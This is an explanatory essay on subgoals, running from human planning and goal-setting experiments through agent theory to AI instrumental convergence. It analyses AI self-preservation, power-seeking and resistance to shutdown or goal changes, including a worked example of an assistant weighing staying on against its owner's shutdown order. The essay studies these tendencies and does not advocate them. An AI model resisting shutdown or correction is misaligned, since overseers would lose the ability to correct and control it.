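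If a single bridge joins the two halves of a town, the bridge is a good subgoal under almost all of these theories, so testing people on such a town can't show which theory is right. Correa and colleagues instead calculated the theories' predictions for all 11,117 possible connected maps of eight places, and drew 30 maps at random from those that offered enough long journeys.

Of the 952 people who finished the online experiment, the researchers kept 806 whose later routes were, on average, no more than 75% longer than necessary. Each participant learned one map by making 60 journeys, half of them only one step long. The screen showed the eight places in a random order around a circle and usually displayed only the connections from the current place, so participants couldn't plan just by looking. They saw all the connections after every fourth journey.

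Participants then considered ten journeys. For each one, they chose a place they would visit on the way and later said which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. At the end, they picked a place they would like to be able to teleport to.

The table shows how much better each model predicted the stated subgoals than random guessing did. Higher numbers are better.

| Model or rule | Improvement over guessing |
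|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, step-by-step search | 5,183 |
| Solway and colleagues' model | 3,930 |
| Tomov and colleagues' model | 3,679 |
| Most connections | 2,534 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 |

The planning-cost model with step-by-step search did better than the two rival theories on all three questions, though the researchers had preregistered only the comparison with Solway and colleagues' model. The betweenness rule did better still on all three. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule to approximate the planning-cost model with less computation, since the two usually select the same places. But they doubt that participants applied the rule exactly, because that requires finding the shortest routes between every pair of places.

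The results rely on participants' reports of their subgoals, which were weakly linked to the routes they had taken. When several routes were equally short, the one a participant had taken agreed with the subgoal she later named in 75.3% of cases, compared with the 70.5% expected from choosing among them at random. The instructions also said that setting subgoals might be helpful, so the experiment can't show how often people set them unprompted. The maps varied, but the researchers didn't make planning harder for some participants than for others. Giving some participants less time would test the central idea more directly.

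### What near goals offer

Someone with both a larger goal and a subgoal can concentrate on either. The usual advice, which comes from goal-setting theory, is to divide a distant goal into concrete, short-term ones. Höchli and colleagues report that, across hundreds of studies, people performed better with specific, challenging goals than with vague ones. Someone who wants to "lose 10 pounds in 2 months" should therefore do better than someone who only wants to "lose weight".

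Near goals have a clear end point, so people can tell how they are doing and correct mistakes early. Reaching one also strengthens what the psychologist Albert Bandura called self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the steps a goal requires. That belief matters for distant goals too, because people put little effort into a goal they don't expect to reach, however important it is to them.

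Studies that compare specific goals with vague ones don't isolate the effect of a nearer deadline. That would require comparing equally specific goals that involve the same amount of work, such as reading 70 pages this week and reading ten pages every day. Most of the studies also covered a single task over a short period, whereas staying healthy involves many tasks over decades.

There is separate evidence that effort rises close to the end of a goal. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes a classic experiment in which rodents ran faster as they approached food at the end of a corridor. Similarly, a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds may find the ninth pound more motivating than the first. Dividing a goal gives people more end points to approach. A goal with no end point can still encourage people somewhat early on, if they measure their progress from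 where they started.

The exercise survey suggests that the timing of a goal's benefits also matters. Over a year, women who exercised for a better daily life reported 25% more exercise than those who did it for their current health, and 34% more than those who did it for their weight or appearance. They also reported 15% more than those who exercised for their health in old age, though this difference was less certain (p = 0.06). Yet women with either health goal rated it as highly as the daily-life group rated theirs. Segar and colleagues think that benefits such as lower stress motivate people more because they notice them quickly, while someone who exercises to prevent a disease gets little sign that it is working.

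If they are right, a goal can be abstract and still bring a benefit the same evening. But the causation could be reversed, because women who exercise more have more chances to notice that it helps them sleep. The women also reported their own exercise, and each could give only one superordinate goal.

### Relaxing once a subgoal is done

Control theory implies a drawback of near goals. A control loop acts to reduce the difference between the current state and a goal, so it stops when the difference disappears. This is useful when a person has everything she wanted, because she can turn to something else, but it is a problem when the goal was only one step of many. Dieters, for example, may regain weight after reaching their target.

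How someone states a goal could affect whether they relax after reaching it. A woman who wants to "lose ten pounds" is finished once she loses them, but if her goal is to "weigh 70 kilos", she has to maintain it, and gaining a kilo gives her a reason to act again. In a layered system, the level above could also respond to the lost ten pounds by setting a new standard. The theory therefore predicts that people will relax only if they stay at their goal and the level above doesn't set a new one.

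Höchli and colleagues cite an experiment with simple online games and a spelling task. Participants with subgoals became more complacent and performed worse than those without, but only when they were certain how far away the overall goal was. Someone who isn't sure how much remains may find it useful to know that she has reached a subgoal.

Höchli, Brügger and colleagues (2019) returned to the question in *Using a Goal Theoretical Perspective to Reduce Negative and Promote Positive Spillover*. Spillover is the effect of one behaviour on others or on the same behaviour later. The paper describes several ways in which a good first action might have bad effects on later behaviour. A person who has behaved well may feel free to behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. Someone who has insulated her house may feel that she has dealt with climate change and need do nothing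 more.

After a good start on a goal, people may relax or keep going. After a workout, someone may decide that she has made progress and can have cake, or that she is a person who looks after her health and should have a salad. Four laboratory studies by Ayelet Fishbach and colleagues, which Höchli and colleagues summarize, suggest that thinking about the larger goal makes people more likely to keep going. Participants who were reminded of that goal were more likely to make two choices that both served it. However, making two choices in a laboratory is very different from keeping up a habit.

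Near goals can also narrow people's attention. In one study, participants had to look up a fact online, and those with a specific plan for where to look mostly overlooked another source that would have helped. Similarly, a manager who sets a six-month sales target may encourage staff to ignore what happens to the company after that.

### The case for superordinate goals

In their review, Höchli and colleagues make a theoretical argument that people pursue long-term goals best when they think about superordinate and subordinate goals together. The studies they cite mostly test separate parts of this argument.

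Part of the argument is that goals people can never finish, such as being healthy, help them persist. After a yoga class, a person still isn't as healthy as she wants to be. On this account, that gap keeps her going after she has met a subgoal, and it may also lead her to eat and sleep better, because these serve the same goal. The closest evidence in the review is a study of telephone fundraisers. For up to a month, fundraisers who read stories about how their work helped others obtained more pledges and more money than those who didn't. That fits the argument, but the stories may have worked in other ways, such as by giving the fundraisers something to talk about.

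Thinking about reasons may also make people more patient. Participants asked why they did something had a weaker preference for immediate benefits over later ones than participants asked how they did it. The choices involved imagined purchases, so they did not test whether people could resist a real temptation.

Thinking about broader goals also makes people more flexible. A jogger who sprains her ankle can't keep jogging, but if she is thinking about her health, she can go to yoga or improve her diet instead. A broad view can also help when two goals conflict. Someone torn between chocolate and a healthy snack might realize that she wants to enjoy good food and stay healthy, and choose a gourmet fruit salad that satisfies both goals.

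Some evidence suggests that having alternatives encourages people. In one study, participants who listed several ways of acquiring a quality they wanted rated it as much easier to acquire than participants who listed one did. The study measured how easy the goal seemed, but people don't always achieve goals that seem easy. Alternatives also have a drawback, because people tend to think each route is less useful when there are others.

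Another weakness of the persistence argument is that a gap that never closes can discourage people as well as motivate them. Unfulfilled goals can also take up attention. In experiments, they interfered with unrelated tasks such as solving anagrams, but the interference disappeared when participants made specific plans for the goals. Imagining success can also reduce effort, because it gives people some of the satisfaction in advance. Höchli and colleagues accept these points and therefore recommend both kinds of goal. They suggest that superordinate goals help most with choosing what to pursue and keeping going, while subordinate goals help most with planning and getting started.

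### A field test with cyclists

The later paper by Höchli and colleagues tested part of this outside the laboratory. A Swiss campaign asked people to cycle to work on at least half of their working days for up to two months. The researchers randomly divided 1,269 participants into four groups, all of which had the campaign's goal:

- The control group had only that goal (327 people).
- The superordinate group explained why they wanted to reach it and why that reason mattered, then completed the sentence "I want to be a person who…" (316 people).
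- The action-step group listed three things that would help them reach it and adopted one as a personal goal (311 people).
- The combined group wrote both a superordinate goal and an action step (315 people).

Participants reported their cycling, exercise and eating before the campaign, at the end of it, and up to seven months later. They also got a reminder roughly every two weeks during the campaign.

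Participants cycled to work on an average of 2.98 days a week before the campaign and 0.88 days more at the end of it. The increase fell to 0.35 days after one month and 0.27 after two. After three months, the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero, and after seven months, in winter, people were cycling less than they had at the start. Because everyone in the study had joined the campaign, the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the weather.

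At the end of the campaign, the superordinate group cycled 0.21 days a week more than the control group, or about one extra day every five weeks (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41 days a week). The paper reports a p-value of 0.020, but its test statistic of 2.03 corresponds to about 0.04 in the usual two-sided test. The other two comparisons with the control group found no clear difference. One of these involved the combined group, which had also written superordinate goals, and its advantage of 0.14 days could easily have been due to chance.

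Superordinate goals made no detectable difference after the campaign ended, when the subordinate goal was gone and they should have helped most. Cycling declined at about the same rate in all four groups, and none of the added goals affected leisure cycling, exercise or diet. This is the most direct test described here of the persistence argument, and the result is evidence against that argument, at least for a goal that people wrote down once and saw again in reminders.

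Höchli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect might have been too small to detect. People in the control group may have thought about their reasons for cycling unprompted. On a five-point scale, the superordinate group rated its goals only about 0.4 points more abstract than the control group rated theirs. Participants were also already cycling an average of 2.98 days of a five-day week before the campaign began, so for many of them, reaching the target may not have felt like finishing anything.

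This also makes the study a weak test of whether people relax after meeting a subgoal. The researchers expected that people might, but found little sign of it. When participants cycled to work more than usual, they tended to cycle more in their free time and eat slightly more fruit and vegetables. Good weather could explain the extra leisure cycling, since it makes both kinds of ride more pleasant. Among people who often cycled to work, cycling more went with exercising more, but among those who rarely did, it went with exercising less, as if the ride had replaced the workout.

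## What keeps a subgoal in the service of its end

Someone who cycles to work and then skips the gym has achieved a subgoal without necessarily getting any fitter. An agent has to stick to a subgoal long enough to benefit from it, but it also has to notice when the subgoal stops helping and avoid damaging the rest of the plan in the meantime.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains intentions about the future as a way of settling questions in advance. A traveller who has decided on the 7:15 train can stop comparing trains and fill in the rest of her partial plan, such as when to leave the hotel and how to get to the station. If she reconsidered the train each time she thought about taxis, she would use up her limited time for thinking, and the friend meeting her couldn't rely on her arrival. A plan is therefore worth keeping fairly stable, though not in all circumstances.

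The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this stability into a definition. An agent keeps a goal of the kind they describe until one of three things happens:

- it believes it has achieved the goal
- it believes the goal is impossible
- the reason it had for the goal lapses.

The woman in the station is guarding her bag so that she knows where her passport, keys and tablets are. She can stop when she boards her train, if she meant to guard it only until then, or if she sees a thief drive off with it. Her reason for guarding it also lapses if she remembers that all three things are at the hotel. This last condition ties the subgoal to its end, much as Anscombe's test did.

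The first two conditions are explicitly about what the agent believes. If somebody empties the bag while she is asleep, she will go on guarding it when she wakes, as the definition requires. The third condition also works only if she connects the news with the goal. She might remember leaving the tablets at the hotel and still not think about the strap round her ankle.

The definition doesn't mention better alternatives. Suppose a locker becomes free. She hasn't finished guarding the bag with the strap, doing so is still possible, and she still wants to know where her things are, so none of the three conditions allows her to switch. One repair is to make "this is the best way I know" part of the reason for the subgoal, but then she has to keep checking all the other ways.

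A worse gap is that an agent could release itself from a goal by making it impossible. If the woman threw the bag under a train, she would believe that she could no longer guard it, and could drop the goal without breaking the rules. She doesn't do this because she still cares about the passport. So rules about when to drop a subgoal aren't enough, and the agent's larger goal also has to affect what it does while pursuing the subgoal.

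### How often to reconsider

An agent that never checks its plan can waste hours on something pointless, but constant checking leaves little time for anything else. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used simulations to study how often an agent should reconsider its plan as its world changes faster. A simple constructed model shows the trade-off.

Suppose a check takes k minutes, the agent checks every n minutes, and in each minute there is a small probability c that the plan becomes pointless. Checking takes up about k/n of the agent's time. When the plan does become pointless, the agent carries on for n/2 minutes on average before finding out, which wastes another cn/2. The share of time it loses is therefore roughly

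k/n + cn/2,

which is smallest when n = √(2k/c).

If a check takes one minute and plans fail about once every 200 minutes, the agent should check every 20 minutes and will lose 10% of its time. If it checked every two minutes, it would lose about half its time. If plans fail once every 50 minutes, it should check every ten minutes and will lose 20%. So if the world changes four times as fast, the agent should check only twice as often.

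How often to check a subgoal depends as much on the time and risk each check involves as on how quickly things change. The woman can glance at her feet every minute, but she should rarely take everything out of the bag to count it, because that is slow and shows other people what she has. The strap round her ankle tugs if anyone moves the bag, so she doesn't have to keep looking. But it only detects movement, so it won't alert her if she left her passport at the hotel.

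### Interrupting an option

The same problem arises in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a program can choose an option, a longer piece of behaviour with its own stopping condition. A program that always finishes its options is fully committed to each one. It could instead compare two values at every step:

- the value of carrying on with the current option
- the value of the best option it could start now.

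It switches if the second is higher.

Suppose a robot is heading to its charger through a door. The door is five steps away, the charger is four steps beyond it, and each step earns a reward of −1. After the robot has taken two steps, somebody opens a fire exit beside it, four steps from the charger. Continuing to the charger through the door would now earn −7, while using the fire exit would earn −4, so switching makes the total for the journey −6 instead of −9.

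If the values are correct, interrupting can't make the program do worse on average, because it only replaces a course of action with one that is worth more. Interrupting can do harm when the values are wrong. For example, a robot whose estimates for two doors fluctuate with each camera image may walk towards one door, turn back, and never leave the room. Its designer could require a new option to be better by some margin before the robot switches, which restores a little commitment. Comparing all the options at every step also uses some of the computation that options were meant to save.

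### The cake and the restaurant

An agent that drops subgoals at the right moment can still do damage while pursuing them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that subgoals have built-in limits that terminal goals lack.

In their first example, a cook cares about baking one chocolate cake and nothing else. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. He has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal. If he melts the oven, breaks the eggs or spills the milk in his hurry to get to the supermarket, he will have cocoa but no cake. He needs no separate rule about looking after the oven, because he wants the cocoa only as far as it helps with the cake.

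Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that if he rushes out with the oven on, he gets the cocoa with probability 0.95, but the kitchen is still usable only 60% of the time. If he turns everything off first, the shop may close, so he gets the cocoa with probability 0.9, and the kitchen is usable 99% of the time. Then

chance of a cake if he rushes = 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57

chance of a cake if he is careful = 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

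A cook who considered only the chance of getting cocoa would rush. The robot made the same mistake when it learned "leave the room" separately and took the nearer door.

In the second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so he has to avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that might be needed for many different dishes. Other chefs work there too, so if he uses some eggs, he has to put the rest where the others will expect them or tell the others where they are. The subgoal of making the cake therefore comes with limits on how unpredictable and secretive he can be.

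Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A chef who wanted to bake a cake for its own sake might grab all the plates at the start, while one baking it for the restaurant would leave plates for his colleagues and wash some if he had a moment.

A commenter on the post explains the cook's restraint differently, arguing that a larger goal usually produces several subgoals at once and that none of them is important enough to override the others. The two explanations seem compatible, and together they suggest that the restraint will fade as the other subgoals disappear. For example, once the cake is in the oven, the cook has no reason to spare the remaining eggs.

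Restraint can also hurt the larger goal. Another commenter points out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which makes every chef's current task impossible for weeks. If the goal is the restaurant's success, the head chef should sometimes close it. An inherited limit is therefore a reason not to disrupt other subgoals, but a large enough gain can outweigh that reason.

### An agent with only instrumental goals

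Wentworth and Lorell compare these limits with corrigibility, AI researchers' term for a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The chef in their example is corrigible only towards other people working for the restaurant, and might be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city.

They hope to extend the idea to everyone. If most plans in the restaurant depend mainly on plates, counter space and money, a chef who doesn't interfere with others' access to these will mostly avoid obstructing anyone's plans, whatever the plans are for. An agent that applied this approach to the whole world would rarely obstruct other people. It would also be predictable and let others find out what it was doing.

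They propose leaving out the terminal goal. A general-purpose mind needs some way of handling subgoals anyway, so they ask why its top-level goal should be a different kind of goal. The resulting agent would respect the subgoals that many ends share, without having a final end of its own.

Nobody has yet given an exact mathematical definition of an instrumental goal with all its limits. Wentworth and Lorell suggest taking a class of optimization problems, splitting them into subproblems and seeing which limits appear. They also suggest training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks, to see whether it learns this kind of goal.

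The AI alignment researcher Max Harms, in a comment on the post, agrees that a larger process will tend to keep its parts correctable. An agent pursuing money for some purpose needs to be able to stop when doing so starts to damage that purpose. But he argues that the restaurant example doesn't depend on goals being instrumental. Two agents who know they share an end will want to coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, whether or not that end is terminal for them.

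Two altruists who each want to feed the same village for its own sake would tell each other where they had put the rice, which seems to support Harms. He would have more trouble explaining the cake example this way, because the cook is alone and still looks after his oven. So Wentworth and Lorell probably have a sound point about how one agent's subgoals limit each other, and a weaker one about how different agents will treat each other.

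Harms also asks what would protect outsiders. He predicts that an agent built to pursue only widely useful subgoals would convert everything it could into batteries, computers and robots, and would learn to guard them from people. He compares a well-behaved subprocess to a limb. Agents clearly want limbs that obey them, but it is harder to know whether an AI would stay like a limb after it became far more powerful than its supervisors.

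The reply from Wentworth and Lorell's side is that he should have been thinking of subgoals, not subagents. Suppose each subgoal is an optimization problem with constraints that keep it from interfering with the others. The hope is that roughly the same constraints show up for many terminal goals. An agent that respected them could work alongside others without knowing their goals. It might still build computers on a large scale, but only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans, and it would leave the computers available for those plans.

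Harms found this helpful and restated it with an example. An agent that wants paperclips builds factories, and must not ruin its ability to make paperclips in the process. It can check each move against the final goal, but this takes a lot of work when it pursues many subgoals at once, because it has to check the combinations. Or it can make only small, local and reversible changes, which lets it look ahead less often. Only the second method could work for an agent with no final goal to check against.

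The difficulty with outsiders remains, because constraints that serve many goals needn't serve everyone's. One commenter describes camping with friends, one of whom played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The friends thought it was harmless because no people were nearby, but the commenter worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Another commenter points out that a chef's habits do little to keep a kitchen pleasant for cockroaches. In both examples, the campers and chefs have already decided whose plans count. One response is that designers would still have to specify something about whom the agent should care about, but perhaps much less precisely than they would have to specify a full set of values.

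Conflict causes another problem, because in policing or war one side's subgoal is to make the other side's subgoals fail. That side can gain by being hard to predict, and its weapons often destroy other things nearby. An agent that avoided obstructing common subgoals would be no use for this work, and one that made exceptions for opponents would need a way to identify them.

### Prices instead of constraints

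One commenter suggests that a single AI managing many projects could give everything an internal price, including robot-hours, iron ore and permission to make noise. It could then judge each decision separately by whether the gain covered the price.

Suppose a kitchen has 12 eggs. Two customers want omelettes that take three eggs each and are worth 12 each. The other six eggs go into cupcakes, which take one egg each and are worth 3. One more egg would allow one more cupcake, so the price of an egg is 3. If a customer asks for a soufflé that takes four eggs, the chef should make it only if it is worth more than 4 × 3 = 12. The chef doesn't need to know about the cupcakes, because the price already reflects their value.

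A fixed rule such as "never use more than five eggs on one dish" does worse in this kitchen, because it would allow the soufflé worth 10 and forbid a six-egg dish worth 50.

Prices only do this under certain conditions. Commenters on the underlying theorem said it assumes that people prefer more of a good to less, and that how much one person wants something doesn't depend on who else has it. Fashion breaks the second assumption. A rich woman may stop wanting a handbag when other people start carrying it, and want it again when they stop, so no price is stable. If two social networks each become more useful as more people join, there can be two stable outcomes, with everyone on one network or everyone on the other.

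Some effects are also very hard to price. People respond to an agent's actions in complicated ways, so the agent may do better to be cautious about its reputation by default and think through each exception separately. Wentworth and Lorell's side was not strongly attached to hard constraints. They hope, in terms of prices, that many different goals lead to similar ways of dividing up property rights, which an agent could then respect.

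Harms remains doubtful about constraints, which he thinks are usually either brittle or crippling. A rule allowing only reversible actions could forbid cooking an egg, or it could have a loophole that a clever agent would find. He would prefer an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, and that stops to ask a person when an action might be less reversible than usual. This works only if there is somebody to ask, and an agent with only instrumental goals does not necessarily answer to anyone.

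### Resources and survival

The restaurant example gives an optimistic picture of subgoals that many ends share, but the better-known argument about them is a warning. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would have certain "drives", whatever its main goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists them as improving itself, protecting itself, keeping its goals intact, acquiring resources and behaving in an economically rational way. For example, even a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more hardware.

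No one has to program these tendencies in. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, destruction would end a system's progress towards almost any objective, so a rational system has a reason to avoid it even if it places no value on its own existence. Some people objected that the word "drive" makes machines sound as if they had human motives. According to *Instrumental succession*, Omohundro meant only a tendency by it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the list as instrumental values for a similar reason.

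Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that achieving certain subgoals would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. A very capable system could therefore have a trivial final goal and still seek resources and survival.

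Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis relies on an account of what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chance of success, which runs into the same difficulty as the earlier example of the slow bus to the airport. The bus got the traveller to her flight, although boarding it had lowered her chances. Whether something raises the chance of success also depends on what it is compared with. Surviving raises the chance of finishing a calculation compared with being destroyed halfway through, but not compared with handing the work to a better machine.

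### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of the thesis mathematically in 2021. They define power as, roughly, an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) calls their set-up the Orbital Markov Model, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Their result is that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

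In a simple hypothetical example, a robot can turn left into room A, or right into a corridor that leads to rooms B and C. It stops in the first room it enters. A designer assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, one to each, which she can do in six ways. In four of them, the 3 is in room B or C, so the best policy starts by turning right. "Orbital" refers to this shuffling of the same rewards among different states. If being switched off is like entering room A, and the corridor leads to 99 rooms, then staying on is best for 99% of the ways of placing 100 different rewards.

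The example assumes that the robot knows the map, follows the best policy and is patient, and that the corridor lets it choose its room. Suppose instead that the robot is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, and that reaching B or C takes two moves while reaching A takes one. The robot then halves the rewards in B and C relative to a reward in A, and turning right is best in only two of the six arrangements.

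The count also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. A company that wants to be able to switch its robot off can put a high reward in room A. Most reward functions favour staying on, but most of the ones people would use may not, and a trained program may not follow the best policy for its reward. The result seems useful mainly as a warning that designers who haven't thought about shutdown shouldn't expect a system to accept it by chance.

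*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that results that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings give only limited support to claims as broad as Bostrom's. It accepts that there is an important truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. In many situations, no suitable notion of power will rank the options, so knowing that agents tend to seek power won't help predict what they will do. This may be true, for example, when an agent must choose between a sum of money and a loyal ally.

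Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts with randomly selected desires and asks what choices they would lead to. He finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom expected, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. A constructed example shows how the second bias can arise. Suppose one action leads to outcome A for certain, another to B for certain, and a third to C or D on the toss of a coin. Each outcome gets a random utility between 0 and 1. The coin toss has the highest expected utility in 7/24 of cases, or about 29%, rather than a third, because averaging two utilities makes very high values rarer.

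### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

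*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all its goals taken together. Suppose finishing a report has a utility of 1 for an AI assistant, and staying on after its owner tells it to shut down would raise its chance of finishing from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7 in expected utility. If the assistant also wants to obey its owner, it will shut down if disobeying would lose it 2 units of utility, but stay on if disobeying would lose it only 0.5. Predicting what it will do therefore requires knowing how much it cares about obeying.

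Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

This shows that usefulness alone isn't enough to establish that catastrophe would follow. The comparison with people is less reassuring, because people who don't rob banks have scruples that came from somewhere, and the dispute is over whether an artificial agent will have them. Thorstad replies that we need a reason to expect AI systems to be so badly misaligned. A system that slightly overvalues green tea also has an undesirable goal, but it wouldn't take over the world to pursue it. Experiments that test language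 models for these tendencies provide more direct evidence than either argument.

### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists both include keeping one's goals. The usual reasoning is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal in the future if it still has the goal then. This applies most clearly to terminal goals. If the woman in the station learns that her bag is empty, she has no reason to make sure she will still want to guard it tomorrow.

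Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their terminal goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it no longer has the goal by the time it would have needed the means.

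A critic in an online discussion of the paper illustrates the argument with a woman called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day the wall is half blue, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has.

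The critic says Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she is giving up something she needs to make it blue. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to achieve it while it still has the goal. The failure happens later, when the goal is no longer its own. The critic answers that someone is irrational because she neglects the necessary means, not because she later fails. A student who burns her notes the night before an exam has already made her mistake by the time she takes it.

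The critic seems right about the moment of decision if Marian still intends to finish the wall. But if she is giving up on the wall by deciding not to press the button, she is coherent, like the ruler who gives up power rather than intend a murder. She would be incoherent only if she kept intending a blue wall while knowingly letting that intention lapse.

Other critics describe the disagreement with utility functions. An agent can judge the future by the goal it has now, or judge each moment by the goal it will have then. If V₀ is its present goal and Vₜ is its goal at time t, it maximizes one of these:

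expected total of V₀(sₜ), using today's goal throughout

expected total of Vₜ(sₜ), using the goal it has at each time

Suppose an agent wants paperclips, makes ten a day for ten days, and could switch to wanting cakes after the first day. If it scores its options by the goal it has today, keeping that goal scores 100 and switching scores 10. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, and it would make ten cakes a day, both options score 100. It would then do better still to switch to a very easy goal, such as wanting each day to end. Agents that score themselves this second way don't protect their goals, but one participant finds them strange because they would immediately switch to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy.

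Several participants conclude that the timing problem affects only extremely short-sighted agents. Southan says this misses the point, because the paper doesn't assume any particular utility function or predict that agents will change their goals. It claims only that they wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they did. He accepts that agents are usually more likely to achieve a goal if they keep it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, for example because people built them to judge the future by their present values.

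Even with those concessions, much of the practical warning still holds. A designer has reason to worry that a system will resist changes to its goals if the systems people build usually do, even if rationality doesn't require it. The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow describes suggests that agents with random desires usually would resist.

An agent that judges by its present goal would also change that goal in some cases. A system that wants paperclips might give up that goal if people were going to switch off any system that had it, and if it expected to make more paperclips in the meantime. In other cases, the change might make no difference to what the agent does. If a system wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and no available action would make more paperclips by killing people, it loses nothing in the short term by dropping the condition against killing.

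Seth Herd, another participant, thinks the real dispute is about what a goal is. He says that telling his boss he had a goal of finishing a report, when he had no desire to finish it, would be closer to a lie than a goal. In his view, a goal includes whatever makes a system choose actions it expects to lead to the result, and this would also stop it from choosing to abandon the goal. Southan agrees that the question of what a goal is needs more work. If a goal is a disposition to bring something about, Herd is right about agents whose disposition extends to choices about their own future motives. But a disposition can be narrower. A woman may reliably eat cake whenever it is offered to her and still do nothing on Monday night to make sure she will want cake on Tuesday.

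## How people come to pursue a means for its own sake

If a woman takes cake whenever someone offers it, an onlooker can't tell whether she wants it every time or takes it only because the plate is in front of her. The same uncertainty arises whenever someone keeps pursuing a means that no longer serves its end. The person may have come to want the means for itself, but may also be acting from habit, have found a new reason, or have lost track of what the means was for.

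### Habit

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised a test for this with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets worthless to the rat. They let it eat its fill of them, or give it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating some.
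3. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count how often it presses.

This is the outcome-devaluation test. The lever must deliver no pellets in the third step, because otherwise the rat could discover while pressing that it no longer liked them and learn to stop. Without pellets, it will press less from the start only if it connects the lever with the pellets and takes account of how little it now wants them. Anscombe's test for whether someone is doing P in order that Q was similar, except that she imagined the means failing to bring about the end, whereas here the end itself has become worthless.

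Rats trained moderately to press a lever for pellets press less if they no longer want the pellets, but rats trained extensively keep pressing. Researchers call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever and its surroundings triggers the pressing, whether or not the rat wants the pellets. Many think that repetition shifts control from one brain system to another, and experiments in which researchers damaged different parts of rats' brains support the idea of two systems.

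The test doesn't show that the rat has come to want lever-pressing for its own sake, though. If it had, it would presumably go to some trouble to reach a lever, whereas a habit only has to make it press when it is already at one. So habit explains how an agent can keep using a means without a purpose, but not how the means becomes a goal.

Repetition doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when the researchers let them drink some beforehand. With further training, some rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less.

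Dickinson has suggested that the variety of an animal's experience matters as well as the amount. A rat that presses at a high, steady rate never finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it may lose track of the connection between pressing and food. He and his colleagues tested this with people who performed two actions to see two video clips. One group could choose between the actions during training, and the other had only one available at a time. Everyone then watched one of the clips until they tired of it. People who had been able to choose preferred the action that produced the other clip. The rest performed both actions equally often, although both groups had practised each action the same number of times.

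### Five attempts to create a habit

There is less evidence that practice alone makes people insensitive to devaluation. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed it, they knew of only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they were full. The 15 people who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than the 16 who had trained for one day did.

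Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a habit by extra training. In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming, which they could cancel by pressing a left foot pedal, and likewise on the right. A rectangle in the middle meant they were safe. One group had two trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that it would get no more shocks. Someone acting on a goal should now ignore the signal for that wrist, while someone with a habit should keep pressing the pedal.

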